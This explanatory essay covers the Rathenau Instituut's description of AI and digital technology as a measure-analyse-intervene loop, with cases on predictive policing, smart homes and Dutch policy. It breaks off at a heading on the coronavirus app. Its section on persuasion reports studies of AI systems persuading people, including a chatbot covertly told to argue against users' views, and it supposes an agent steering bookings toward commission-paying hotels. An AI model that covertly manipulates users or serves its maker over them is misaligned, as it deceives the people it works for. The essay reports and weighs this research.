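# The Rathenau Instituut's view of AI and digital technology as a cybernetic loop

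## What the institute means by a cybernetic loop

The Rathenau Instituut is a Dutch public body in The Hague that studies the effects of science and technology on society. Since 2017 its researchers have described digitalisation, the spread of digital technologies through society, as a cybernetic loop. A system measures people or things, analyses the data, intervenes based on the analysis, and then measures again to detect the intervention's effect. In this account, artificial intelligence (AI) is one of eight areas of technology that together make the loop possible.

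The institute works in technology assessment, which studies the social effects of technology to inform parliaments and public debate. *Urgent Upgrade* (Kool, Timmer and colleagues, 2017) traces the institute's history to a commission that advised the Dutch government in 1979 on the social impact of automation. Gerhart Rathenau, a former director of the Philips research laboratory, chaired the commission, which recommended that the country track new technology systematically. That led to the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment, which later took Rathenau's name. Its legal task is to contribute to public debate and political judgement, particularly in the two houses of the Dutch parliament and in the European Parliament. Rinie van Est co-wrote most of the texts on the loop. The Rathenau Instituut (2021) listed him as professor of Technology Assessment and Governance at Eindhoven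 University of Technology and as coordinator of its work on the "smart society".

The institute's work on the loop began with a request from parliament. On 23 September 2014, in a debate about privacy and the intelligence services, Senator Gerkens tabled a motion on the Internet of Things, the growing network of everyday devices with sensors and internet connections. The motion, which the Dutch Senate adopted, asked the government to have the institute investigate whether the country needed a committee to advise on the ethics of digitalisation. Linda Kool, Jelte Timmer, Lambèr Royakkers and van Est responded with *Urgent Upgrade*, which the institute published on 9 February 2017. Much of the report concerns seven public values and the institutions that should protect them, but it first had to explain how the technology had changed.

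### From three worlds to a loop

Kool and colleagues divide life into three "worlds" that people have been turning into data. The material world includes factories, public space and the home. The biological world is the body, the brain and human behaviour. The socio-cultural world is communication, cultural products and organisations. Kool and colleagues admit that they drew these borders for convenience. They place music in the socio-cultural world although it has instruments and physical carriers, and behaviour in the biological world although social and cultural influences shape it too.

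All three are increasingly represented in a fourth, digital world, which consists of stored data and the software that processes them. For a long time, digitalisation mostly meant collecting data, so data moved mainly from the physical world into the digital one. The new phase begins when organisations can analyse the data on a large scale and apply the results immediately. A train manufacturer with sensors on its fleet can repair an engine before it fails and send technicians where the data show they are needed. A self-driving car steers by a digital map and adds to that map as it drives. Internet companies track what users do, build profiles of them, and choose in real time which information, products or prices to show.

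The process is a loop because, after the intervention, the system can measure the effect, analyse it, adjust, and start another round. A digital learning platform completes the loop when it sets a pupil an exercise, records the answers and uses them to pick the next exercise. Kool and colleagues say only that a system can measure the impact of an intervention, not that it always does. A company that sends out a personalised offer without ever checking the response completes three steps but does not close the loop.

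The institute is careful not to overstate how new the loop is. It writes that the loop "seems" to have ushered in a new phase, and its actual claim is that real-time intervention has become easier, at an ever finer level of detail. That caution is wise, since machines that correct themselves by feedback are much older than the internet. The newer part is how many things, including people, a single digital system can now measure and act on.

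### The eight technologies, and AI among them

*Urgent Upgrade* selects eight areas of technology, two from each world, as likely to shape digital society in the following years. In a follow-up in *Directed digitalisation*, Kool, Dujso and van Est (2018) placed each area at the stage of the loop where it mainly operates.

| Area of technology | What it covers | World | Main stage in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
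| Robotics | Machines that carry out physical tasks | Material | Intervening |
| Internet of Things | Connected devices with sensors | Material | Measuring (the diagram lists "sensors") |
| Biometrics | Identifying people by face, voice, gait and so on | Biological | Measuring |
| Persuasive technology | Technology designed to change what people do or think | Biological | Intervening |
| Digital platforms | Online services that organise transactions, such as Uber | Socio-cultural | Measuring |
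| Virtual and augmented reality, social media | Simulated surroundings, digital layers over real ones, online networks | Socio-cultural | Intervening |
| Big data and algorithms | Software that finds patterns in very large data sets | Digital | Analysing |
| Artificial intelligence | Systems with "a form of intelligence", including self-learning software | Digital | Analysing |

AI sits in the middle of the loop, next to big data. It does not itself observe people or act on them. Sensors and platforms supply it with data, and a robot, a news feed or a price carries its output back into the world. This placement is rough, as the 2018 paper acknowledges with the example of Facebook, which collects data, analyses them and adapts its own pages within one service. AI also appears in other rows of the table, since the 2017 report mentions its use in robots and smart environments. Still, the diagram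 is useful because it directs people worried about an AI system's effects to the camera that supplies its data and the screen that shows its output, as well as to the model.

### Where the idea came from

Kool and colleagues present the loop as a return to the "cybernetic thinking" of the 1950s and 1960s. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had named the field cybernetics, from the Greek for steering, in a 1948 book on control and communication "in the animal and the machine". He described animals and machines as information processors that act toward a goal, check whether the action brought them closer to it, and correct themselves if it did not.

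The institute adopted Wiener's idea of information processing more fully than his idea of a goal. *Urgent Upgrade* describes the basic idea of cybernetics as the view that people can understand biological, social and cognitive processes as information processes, and can therefore program and control them digitally. Royakkers and van Est (2020) use nearly the same formula in *The New Digital Wave of Rationalization*, an article about the loss of autonomy. This idea explains why one scheme can cover both a train engine and a teenager on social media. But the formula leaves out Wiener's goal, which steering requires.

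A second source is the institute's own earlier work. In *Intimate technology*, an essay for a general audience, van Est (2014) argued that technology was settling in us (brain implants) and between us (social media), gathering knowledge about us (supermarket records of customers' purchases) and starting to behave just like us (lifelike chatbots). He traced this to the years after the Second World War, when scientists in genetics, neurology, computing and other fields set out to map, control and mimic human nature. He wrote that the goal had stayed the same since the late 1940s but had come much closer. In the preface, Jan Staman, the institute's director at the time, added that the most sensitive ethical questions concerned the use of information technology to influence behaviour. The institute was therefore interested in how technology steers people before it described the loop. Van Est's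 four headings sort technologies by their closeness to people, whereas the loop puts their operations in order.

The institute's work on big data already followed that order. *De datagedreven samenleving* ("The data-driven society"; Kool, Timmer and van Est, 2015) describes how organisations collect data, use software to find patterns in them, and put the results to use. One of its cases is CityPulse, a project on Stratumseind, a nightlife street in Eindhoven. Smart cameras recorded where people were, how fast they moved and which café drew the biggest crowd. Analysts looked for patterns, added data from social media and passed the results to the city and the police, who decided whether to act. Early on, the system registered the start of a fight when two groups lined up and moved towards each other in a rehearsed dance for the opening of a new café.

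CityPulse has all three stages, with people between the second and the third. The 2017 report adds that software may now carry out the intervention itself, immediately, and that the result becomes new data. These data improve the system only if somebody or something recognises its mistakes. In the example of the dancers, a police officer who walks over can see that they are dancing, but this improves the software only if the officer's finding is fed back into it.

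### Three wordings

The names of the stages vary between texts. *Urgent Upgrade* mostly uses "measuring", "analysing" and "intervening", with "profiling" as an alternative for the middle stage. By 2018 the diagram concerns only people, and its stages are measuring them, profiling them and intervening in their lives. Melanie Peters, Staman's successor as director, gives a third version in *Artificial Intelligence, what's New?* (29 November 2018), an article for the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. Peters (2018) calls an artificial system intelligent when it can sense, decide and act.

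| Text | Measuring | Analysing | Intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kool and colleagues, *Urgent Upgrade* | Measure | Analyse | Intervene |
| Kool and colleagues, *Directed digitalisation* | Measure people | Profile people | Intervene in people's lives |
| Peters | Sense (collect data) | Decide (profile) | Act (give advice, show a piece of news) |

The institute's *Human rights in the robot age* (van Est and Gerritsen, 2017) also draws on the stages to propose a human right "to not be measured, analysed or coached".

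These differences in wording change what the loop covers. "Analysing" can apply to an engine or a person, but "profiling" means sorting or characterising people, so the 2018 wording narrows the loop to the cases that trouble the institute most, although the 2018 text still uses a thermostat and a streetlamp as examples. Peters makes a bigger change by defining AI as the entire loop, whereas the institute's diagram places it in the second stage. She was trying to make a buzzword less impressive, and she added that a calculator is artificial intelligence too. That is hard to reconcile with her own three verbs, because a calculator collects no data about its surroundings and changes nothing beyond its own display. She thought the new element was the amount of data that 5G networks would make available, and the danger was automatic decisions that nobody can appeal against.

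The diagram is the more useful of the two because it separates things that different people may own and could switch off independently. Another problem with Peters's middle column is that she writes "decide (profile)" as if the two were one operation. A profile describes a household, for example as getting up at seven. A decision is an instruction, such as to turn the heating on at half past six, and deriving it from the profile requires some idea of what the heating is for.

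### A thermostat, three times over

A thermostat illustrates the gap. Suppose the owner sets it to 20 degrees and the sensor reads 18. The device subtracts the reading from the target and, because the result is a shortfall of 2 degrees, turns the boiler on. It keeps comparing the two and turns the boiler off when the reading reaches 20. If the target is *r* and the reading is *y*, the error is *e* = *r* − *y*, and the boiler runs while *e* is greater than zero.

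In the institute's terms, the device measures the temperature, analyses the reading and intervenes. This is correct, but it does not specify whether the boiler goes on. If the owner had chosen 16 degrees, the sensor would still read 18, but *e* would be −2 and the boiler would stay off. The same sensor, subtraction and boiler would let the room get colder instead of warmer because the target, which comes from outside, was different. A control loop needs a target, or something that serves the same purpose, and the three-stage description does not mention one.

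The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2020) notes in *Smart technologies* that a narrow, machine-centred reading of cybernetics treats it as a type of regulation with three parts: setting a standard, monitoring behaviour and modifying behaviour. Monitoring corresponds to the institute's measuring, and modifying to its intervening, but the institute's scheme has no step for setting the standard.

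In a smart home, software records for a few weeks that the occupants turn the heating up to 20 degrees at seven in the morning and down to 16 at eleven at night, and then makes those changes itself. The target temperature now comes from the software's analysis, but people still supply the goal, because someone decided that the software should treat past settings as evidence of what the occupants want, and how much weight it should give the gas bill. If the designer makes the software count fuel use as a cost, the house may settle at 19 degrees instead of 20, and the occupants may never notice.

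*Urgent Upgrade* describes a smart home twice, but only the first description makes the loop's purpose clear. In the summary, the house measures the temperature, analyses the occupants' preferences and sets the thermostat to the temperature they want, which serves their comfort. In the concluding chapter, a smart meter measures their energy consumption, and the system adjusts the thermostat based on that profile. This second description would fit a system meant to provide comfort, save money or benefit the energy company. Hildebrandt similarly remarks that a smart thermostat's adaptation to its users may suit them, or it may suit those who profit from the data about their behaviour.

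In the last version, a service aims to keep a household's electricity use to 10 kilowatt-hours a day, but the meter shows 12. The gap is again 2, but there is no boiler to switch on or off. Instead, the service turns a lamp in the living room red, or sends a message about how little the neighbours use. The occupants turn off some lights, the meter drops to 11, and the lamp fades to orange. The service now controls the occupants' behaviour instead of a boiler.

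The example is invented, but its parts are real. *Urgent Upgrade* mentions smart thermostats, connected to the energy supplier, that show people how their consumption compares with that of others. It also cites experiments, from research on influencing people who are paying little conscious attention, in which feedback on energy use seemed to work better through colour than through figures. These experiments are modest evidence, because they compare forms of feedback and do not show that such a service could hold a household to a target for months.

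Such a service is not sinister in itself either. The occupants may have chosen the 10 kilowatt-hour figure themselves to save money, in which case the red lamp helps them stick to it. Or the supplier may have chosen it, without telling them, to reduce the load on its network. The meter, software and lamp would be identical in both cases, so studying how the system measures, analyses and intervenes would not distinguish them. One would have to find out who picked the figure and whether the household can change it.

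The loop has no separate stage for the system's goal, so a reader who works through the diagram box by box will not find it. *Urgent Upgrade* does recognise the role of goals in its discussion of discrimination, where it says that people always program computers "with certain goals, assumptions and ideas". Its discussion of the balance of power adds that whoever controls the software in a product determines how others can use it. The loop was probably never meant as a full theory of control. The institute uses it to sort ethical problems by the stage at which they arise, with privacy problems mostly under measuring and unequal treatment mostly under analysing.

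For Hildebrandt, the most important question about smart technologies is whose control they facilitate. Her article also suggests why the answer may not be a single party. She points out that a smart home can consist of many devices that each follow their own goal or script, and that their interaction produces overall behaviour nobody specified. For example, the thermostat may follow the occupants' habits, the meter the supplier's tariff, and the lamp a government savings target. When these goals conflict, the house may behave in a way that nobody chose.

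## Two cases of steering people: predictive policing and personalised messages

Steering people is less straightforward than heating a room, where the boiler reliably raises the temperature without affecting the thermometer's accuracy. In predictive policing, one of the examples in *Urgent Upgrade*, the intervention can make the next measurement less accurate. With personalised feeds and messages, another of its examples, it is unclear how well the intervention works.

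### Predictive policing

In predictive policing, software forecasts where or when crime will occur and the police send officers there. This is reasonable to try because crime is not randomly distributed, as the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) points out, and a force with too few officers has to concentrate them somewhere.

In predictive policing, the measurements are recorded offences, the analysis identifies the places with the most records, and the intervention is a patrol. The patrol's reports then go back into the data. Kool and colleagues warn that this can create a self-fulfilling prophecy. More officers in an area notice more offences, which adds to the area's records and leads the software to predict more crime there.

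In an invented example, two districts, North and South, each have 100 offences a month. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol records 5% of the offences in its district. For historical reasons, six patrols work in North and four in South, so the police record 30 offences in North and 20 in South. Software that uses only these records will estimate that North has 50% more crime than South, although the true numbers are equal.

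Suppose the police now share out patrols in proportion to the records. North has 30 of the 50 records, so it gets six of the ten patrols. The next month's records are again 30 and 20, and the false difference persists. The forecast also comes true every month, so the software looks accurate. If the police instead treat North as a hot spot and send eight patrols there and two to South, the records become 40 and 10. North now appears to have four times as much crime as South, although the number of offences has not changed in either district.

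Proportional sharing looks harmless here only because the districts are equal. Under that rule, next month's ratio of patrols is this month's ratio multiplied by the ratio of true offences. When the districts have equal offences, the multiplier is 1 and the ratio of patrols stays the same. But if North actually has 120 offences to South's 100, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.2 every month. Starting from five patrols each, after ten months the police would be sending about 8.6 patrols to North and 1.4 to South, a ratio of about six to one, even though North has only a fifth more offences.

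All this assumes that the police learn about crime only from their own patrols. Suppose residents of each district report 50 of the 100 offences themselves, and each patrol records 5% of the other 50. With six patrols in North and four in South, the police then have 65 and 60 records. Dividing the patrols in proportion to these records sends 5.2 to North and 4.8 to South, and the following month's records are 63 and 62. The false difference almost disappears after one correction because most of the records no longer depend on where the officers were.

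So the danger varies with the type of offence. It should be greatest for offences like drug possession, which hardly anyone reports, and smaller for burglary, where victims tend to call the police, if only for the insurance. The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System was closer to the safer end, since it predicted where and when burglaries and robberies would take place. The police used it for more than ten years. They stopped at the end of 2025, according to *Heeft elk veiligheidsprobleem wel een AI-oplossing nodig?* (2026) ("Does every safety problem need an AI solution?"), an item on the Dutch news site Drimble. This is evidence that people can switch off such a loop even after a decade, but not that the system's records had spiralled, since police may also drop a forecast because it adds little to what officers already know.

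Kool and colleagues also apply the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" to credit scores, but the mechanism is different. In the policing example, only the records are wrong, and the police could correct them with a survey of victims. A lender, however, gives someone with a poor score stricter conditions, which make that person more likely to fall behind on repayments. If the borrower does fall behind, the next measurement is accurate and better data would not help. The Dutch Data Protection Authority uses the term "digital predestination" for the danger that people cannot escape their profile.

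### Personalised feeds and messages

A personalised news feed can complete the loop in seconds. The service tracks what a user opens, skips and lingers on. Software turns this into a profile, in effect a set of guesses about what the user will respond to, and the service shows the items most likely to get a response. The user's next click is the new measurement.

Feeds have a problem similar to the patrol problem, because a service gets data only about the items it shows. If it never shows someone an article about opera, it can't find out that they would have read it. This is one way to understand the "filter bubble" that Kool and colleagues describe, in which a system suggests only news and contacts that match the user's past behaviour.

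Most of the alarming claims about personalisation concern profiling. Kool and colleagues cite research that inferred people's sexual preference, religion and politics from their Facebook likes. In *The obsolescence of politics*, Nosthoff and Maschewski (2019) recount the psychologist Michal Kosinski's claim that with 150 likes an algorithm can assess a person better than close relatives can, and with 300, better than the person's partner can. They also discuss Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used such methods to aim political advertisements at voters. But profiling is only the second stage of the loop. Changing what a person thinks is a further step, and a company could be excellent at profiling people but poor at influencing them.

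Experiments on persuasion suggest that the profile adds little. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four types of persuasive AI, all of which changed people's attitudes and their support for candidates. However, neither tailoring the message to the recipient nor letting the recipient talk with the AI had much more effect than one generic message.

Other results on the value of conversation differ. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested opinions on British political issues and found that conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than fixed messages from the same models. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with the older model remained. An AI's ability to answer objections may well make it more persuasive, but this is different from exploiting a person's profile.

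In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, among others, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and stood to earn bonuses of £1,000. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity. Its advantage seems to have come from the quantity of information it can produce quickly, rather than from intimate knowledge of the person it was persuading. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it.

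These experiments share a limitation, which is that the participants agreed to sit through an argument. Outside a study, a person can close the window. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the persuasion has to fit into ordinary use. They registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

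- One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- A second group had the same kind of chatbot without the hidden instruction.
- The third group also had the ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

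This study is the best available evidence on the institute's fear, since it tests a system that has the user's opinion on record and tries to change it whenever the subject comes up, week after week. However, it covers only one kind of policy. The covert chatbot also depended on users to raise the subject, so the small effect may reflect scarce opportunities more than weak arguments. This hardly matters for everyday use, where opportunities would also be scarce, but it would matter if a company built a product that kept steering the conversation back to politics. The 21 points should not be taken as permanent. If they faded as fast as the effect in the British experiment, about eight would be left after a month, but this estimate is rough because it combines two different studies.

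One point could decide a close election, but only if one side controlled the chatbots and the other did nothing. In surveys of 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. These advertisements, the usual alternative, are not very powerful either. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which they moved vote choice by 0.7 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Its own experiments found a clear effect when someone had told the model to argue for a side, and none when the model simply gave information. The effect therefore depended on an instruction that comes from outside the three stages.

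Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for AI persuasion outside experiments and finds no evidence of it, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models as everyone else. This is weaker evidence than the field experiment, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot, but the two findings agree. The difficulty seems more likely to be getting people to have the conversation in the first place than getting them to act on their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

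Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. The institute worries about both, and also about influence that people barely notice, such as the colour of a lamp. Experiments with written arguments cannot settle how strongly a lamp's colour influences people.

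### Weber's iron cage

Royakkers and van Est, researchers at the institute, make a broader argument about autonomy that does not depend on anyone changing their mind. They draw it from the German sociologist Max Weber, who thought at the beginning of the twentieth century that a belief in rationality had come to dominate the modern West. People prized efficiency, predictability, calculation and control, and pursued them partly by replacing human judgement with technology. Weber saw benefits in this, such as cheaper goods of consistent quality, but he also feared an "iron cage", in which systems meant to serve people reduce their freedom and treat them as instruments. Rational systems can even fail by their own standard, as when a bureaucracy has so many rules that it becomes inefficient.

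Royakkers and van Est argue that cybernetics extends this faith in calculation to living things and societies, and that the loop extends rationalisation from the factory and the office into the home, the body and social life. They worry about a "digital or cybernetic cage" that would deprive people of their autonomy, meaning the ability to set their own goals in life and choose how to pursue them. They say this loss comes when digitalisation overshoots, not that it must happen. But they consider the supervision of autonomy "hardly organized", and they want a public debate about which human qualities people want to keep.

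The argument rests on literature and examples rather than measured effects, as does the survey of ethical problems in *Urgent Upgrade*. For each technology, Kool and colleagues searched for publications from 2010 onwards with terms such as "ethics" and "moral", found about 100, and kept the 20 to 40 that seemed most relevant. They say they concentrated on possible undesirable effects. This is a reasonable way to identify possible problems, but it cannot show how often they occur.

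Even so, the persuasion experiments weaken the autonomy argument less than one might expect, because a loop can restrict people whatever they believe. At Uber, as Kool and colleagues describe it, passengers rated drivers, the average score was 4.8 stars, and the company could remove drivers who fell below 4.6. Drivers therefore had to stay cheerful with every passenger, while an ordinary taxi driver could be grumpy. This example has all three stages of the loop, and they steer behaviour effectively. Drivers complied because they needed the income, so nobody had to persuade them that cheerfulness was a virtue.

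Not every form of steering reduces autonomy, and Kool and colleagues take a useful test from the philosopher Spahn. He thinks persuasive technology should train people instead of manipulating them. It should serve a goal that the user shares and eventually make itself unnecessary. A dashboard that helps a willing driver save fuel could pass, but a rating system that a driver must satisfy for as long as he works could not, because it never becomes unnecessary. The second condition is strict, since even a parking sensor would fail it, and most people are glad to keep theirs.

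### Control and politics

The persuasion results suggest that describing digital systems as loops can make their control sound more complete than it is. A diagram with an arrow from "intervene" back to "measure" does not show how small the effect of the intervention might be, such as a shift of a single point in eight weeks. The institute could fairly reply that the effect a system measures may be close to zero. But this does not support the stronger cybernetic claim that people can program and control social processes.

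Nosthoff and Maschewski criticise cybernetic thinking from nearly the opposite direction, taking the control seriously and objecting to what it displaces. They draw on Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote in 1956 that people had built machines "onto which one can foist responsibility". They see the same temptation in proposals for "smart states" and "algorithmic regulation", which treat government as keeping a system running smoothly. In their view, people gradually lose the ability to arrange their world differently. Control can also work through people willingly adapting and correcting themselves, as when an Uber driver learns to smile before the passenger gets in. It does not need someone to set a target from outside, as a thermostat does.

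In a 2026 interview with the Institute of Network Cultures, a research centre in Amsterdam, Nosthoff recalled an older complaint by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the political scientist Wolf-Dieter Narr that the language of systems was too abstract and had lost its connection to questions about inequality, participation and resistance. She also said that many of today's "smart" systems do not work. This conflicts less with the 2019 article than it seems to, because police who defer to a crime forecast will send eight patrols to North even if the forecast is poor.

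The institute partly addresses this. Its list of public values includes equity and the balance of power, and *Urgent Upgrade* asks who sets the standard in persuasive technology and notes that users cannot argue with a device as they can with another person. But these concerns come from the text around the diagram. Someone who had only the diagram would look at the two districts and ask for better crime data. The residents of North might ask why the money goes to patrols and not to street lighting, or why nobody consulted them. Better measurement does not answer either question, and the loop gives no reason to ask them.

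### Chatbots and agents

Royakkers and van Est published their article two years before ChatGPT appeared, and chatbots fit the three stages less neatly than a smart meter does. A chatbot needs no sensor, because the user types the input. It also needs no stored profile, and would gain little from one if Argyle and colleagues are right. The same model interprets the user's message and writes the reply, so analysing and intervening are not obviously separate stages.

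There is still a loop, but it runs inside the conversation. The user's answer shows how they received the last argument, and the chatbot can adjust the next one accordingly. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a more literal version. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets each debated four topics with a chatbot that took the opposing side. The chatbot adapted to physical signals from the headset, and the experimenters first told participants before the third conversation that it would read their heart rate and pupil size. The study shows that a chatbot can measure a person's body, interpret the signals and change its argument within one exchange, but it is far too small to establish how much such sensing adds to persuasion. Kool and colleagues had already warned about threats to "mental privacy" from technology that reads feelings people try to hide.

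AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser, fit the loop better in one respect. They look something up, decide, act and check the result, much as in Peters's definition of an intelligent system. But agents often measure and change something other than a person. An agent that books a train journey reads timetables and alters a reservation to meet a goal the traveller set. The institute's worry about steering people applies again if the agent favours hotels that pay its maker a commission.

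Agents also make it harder to switch off just one stage. With CityPulse, the city could remove the cameras and keep the software. But an agent may choose which pages to read and which tool to use next, so a regulator who wanted to limit only the measuring would have to restrict the whole program.

A single loop no longer describes what happens when many such systems act on one another. Kool and colleagues give an early example, the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs sold large amounts of shares within seconds and the stock exchange lost billions, most of which it soon recovered. Each program intervened by trading, which changed the prices that the other programs were measuring and reacting to.

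## What the institute asked of Dutch government, and what followed

In *Urgent Upgrade*, Kool and colleagues advised against the ethics committee that the Senate had asked about, and proposed five other measures. They based this advice on the loop, arguing that Dutch law had developed around measuring, while the newer problems arose when organisations analysed the data or used them to intervene.

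### Where the seven values sit in the loop

Dutch history largely supports this. The 1971 census set off a heated privacy debate, which led to a constitutional right to privacy in 1983 and an act on registering personal data in 1988. By 2017 the country had a data protection authority that could impose fines, organisations had to report harmful data leaks, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was due to apply from May 2018. Kool and colleagues found that comparable arrangements for autonomy, human dignity and the balance of power had yet to emerge.

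| Public value | Main stage, according to Kool and colleagues | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Measuring | Devices at home that record what people do |
| Equity | Analysing | A profile that costs someone a loan |
| Control over technology | Analysing and intervening | A medical diagnosis by software that nobody can explain |
| Autonomy | Intervening | Software that filters people's choices |
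| Human dignity | Intervening | Robots that take over human work |
| Security | None given | A hacker who steers a car remotely |
| Balance of power | None given | A company that decides how customers can use a product |

Security and the balance of power concern every stage of the loop. A hacker can steal the data, tamper with the software or take over the brakes, and the balance of power depends on who owns the whole loop.

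Even the other values are hard to confine to one stage. *Update vereist* ("Update required", 2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), describes software that Amazon used to select job applicants. The software put women's letters at the bottom of the pile because it had learned from past data about an industry with more men than women. The data therefore caused the unequal treatment that appeared in the analysis.

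Legal rules also apply across the stages of the loop. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decisions, including those based on profiling, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Kool and colleagues mention the regulation as a framework for scrutinising such decisions. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, a government system that combined data to detect fraud. The court found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life, and that the use of SyRI was too hard to check. It thus applied the right to private life, which the institute's scheme places under measuring, to a system for analysing data.

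Legal protection therefore seems to extend beyond measuring, but to weaken at later stages of the loop. Article 22 probably does not cover a lamp that turns red when a household uses too much electricity, because a change of colour is hardly a decision with serious effects. It also does not clearly cover a burglary forecast, which concerns a street and leaves the decision to the police. Similarly, human rights treaties explicitly name privacy and equal treatment, but lawyers have to derive autonomy and control over technology from other rights.

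Protection at the measuring stage relies heavily on consent. Kool and colleagues doubted that consent could work once each person had dozens of devices around them, all with their own data streams.

### Five gaps, five proposals and no ethics committee

Kool and colleagues looked at how scientists, courts, campaigners, politicians and supervisors dealt with these problems, and found five "blind spots". Their five proposals match these blind spots fairly closely.

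| Gap | Proposed action |
|---|---|
| New ethical issues rarely became policy, ministries did not coordinate, and political debate was sporadic | A working group of several ministries to write a government vision; regular debates in both houses of parliament |
| Weak protection of fundamental rights in digital society | The same working group to explore how to protect them |
| Supervisors lacked strength and did not consult one another enough | A stronger role for supervisors, with joint agreements on who does what |
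| Unclear responsibilities for companies | A "Digitization Agreement" between business, government and civil society |
| Weak opposing voices and little public debate | A national debate |

Kool and colleagues thought the government could strengthen supervisors without creating new ones, and that existing mandates might often be enough if it set conditions when buying software. Schools, hospitals and courts increasingly depend on private suppliers, and a supervisor cannot check a system if the contract gives nobody access to its workings. The Digitization Agreement would follow the model of the Dutch Energy Agreement. Companies would work out their duty of care in codes of conduct, and could assess the ethical effects of a product early on, as they already did for privacy.

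The institute argued against an ethics committee because ministries and companies could "park" difficult questions with it and wait. It also argued that an advisory body could not repair supervision or make ministries cooperate, and that its own study had already done much of a committee's groundwork. This last argument is weak, because someone would still have to examine a system built in 2020, even with a list of issues from 2017. The argument about parking questions is better, although ministries could also park them with a working group of civil servants.

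Their own history of Dutch committees describes a stronger alternative. Committees on animal experiments weighed the animals' suffering against the purpose of the test, and their advice was binding. If a central committee confirmed a refusal, the experiment could not go ahead. A digital ethics committee with such powers would be harder to ignore, but many digital services have no obvious point at which someone would have to ask its permission. A news feed that adjusts to every click may also work quite differently a month after it is approved.

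### The cabinet's answer

The interior minister, Ollongren (2018), replied to both *Urgent Upgrade* and the institute's report on human rights in the robot age on 9 March 2018, in *Kabinetsreactie op de rapporten «Opwaarderen. Het borgen van publieke waarden»* ("Cabinet response to the reports"). She accepted the working group, which her ministry would lead. She agreed that supervision could be stronger, and planned to raise the data protection authority's budget by €5 million in 2018 and a further €2 million from 2019, which would nearly double it. She promised more public dialogues, and acknowledged that earlier ones had mostly concerned privacy and data protection. She did not address the Digitization Agreement in her letter.

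The main disagreement was about the law. The institute had written that existing ethical and legal systems were often unprepared for the new technologies. Ollongren replied that fundamental rights are broadly worded, enforceable, and valid online as well as offline, so legislators and courts had enough room to apply them to new cases. She did not rule out changes, but wanted research first. The ministry had already commissioned a study of how algorithms affect human rights, and the cabinet would ask the Scientific Council for Government Policy for advice on AI and public values. Doing the research first was defensible, though it delayed any new legislation.

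Ollongren's treatment of covert influence is less convincing. The institute had suggested exploring a right not to be secretly influenced, and she thought existing law already contained it. For influence by a company or another citizen, she pointed to consent, the duties of whoever processes the data, and people's right to know about the processing, all of which are rules about data. A household that agrees to share its meter readings has not agreed to let the supplier use a coloured lamp to change its habits. She used data protection rules to answer a question about intervening in people's behaviour, which is roughly what the institute had complained about.

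### A second round, and a committee after all

In *Directed digitalisation*, published later in 2018, Kool and colleagues reviewed the period from January 2017 to June 2018. On privacy and security, the government had moved from making policy to carrying it out. Understanding algorithms, protecting democracy and creating a fair data economy were on the agenda, but without concrete measures. This fits the claim that problems of measuring get attention first. However, facial recognition, which is a way of measuring people, was barely on the agenda. Policymakers seem to have moved fastest where they already had laws and supervisors, whatever the stage of the loop.

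The review ended with five new recommendations:

- Government should treat public values as the starting point of innovation, where it had often left them until last.
- It should write one agenda and action plan for the ethical side of digitalisation, including neglected subjects such as facial recognition.
- It should keep investing in supervisors and check whether their new powers and money were sufficient.
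- Companies should anticipate the social effects of their products and put their human rights duties into practice.
- Citizens should learn about technology's possibilities and risks and have a part in decisions about it, which the institute calls "technological citizenship".

This list does not include the Digitization Agreement. The appeal to companies partly overlaps with it but is weaker, because an agreement would have recorded who had promised what.

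Parliament also examined how it handled digital issues. On 2 July 2019 the House of Representatives set up a temporary committee on the digital future, chaired by Kathalijne Buitenweg. The Tweede Kamer report found that often only a handful of members worked on digital issues at any one time. In October 2019 the cabinet sent three letters about AI on a single day, and three committees with different spokespeople dealt with them separately.

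One of its cases supports the institute's argument particularly well. When members debated cameras that read number plates, they discussed in detail how long the police could keep the records, but hardly discussed what the measurements were for. They paid no attention to how widely the police might use the technology or whether it was desirable.

The committee recommended a permanent committee for digital affairs, and the House created one. Its members can question ministers and amend laws, unlike those of the ethics committee that the Senate had in mind. In *De stand van digitaal Nederland* ("The state of the digital Netherlands"), Kool, Hamer and colleagues (2021) called the new committee crucial but judged the country's measures as a whole insufficient. They considered many of the ethical codes and agreements too weak or too voluntary, and now gave priority to strong legislation and supervision.

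### The coronavirus app

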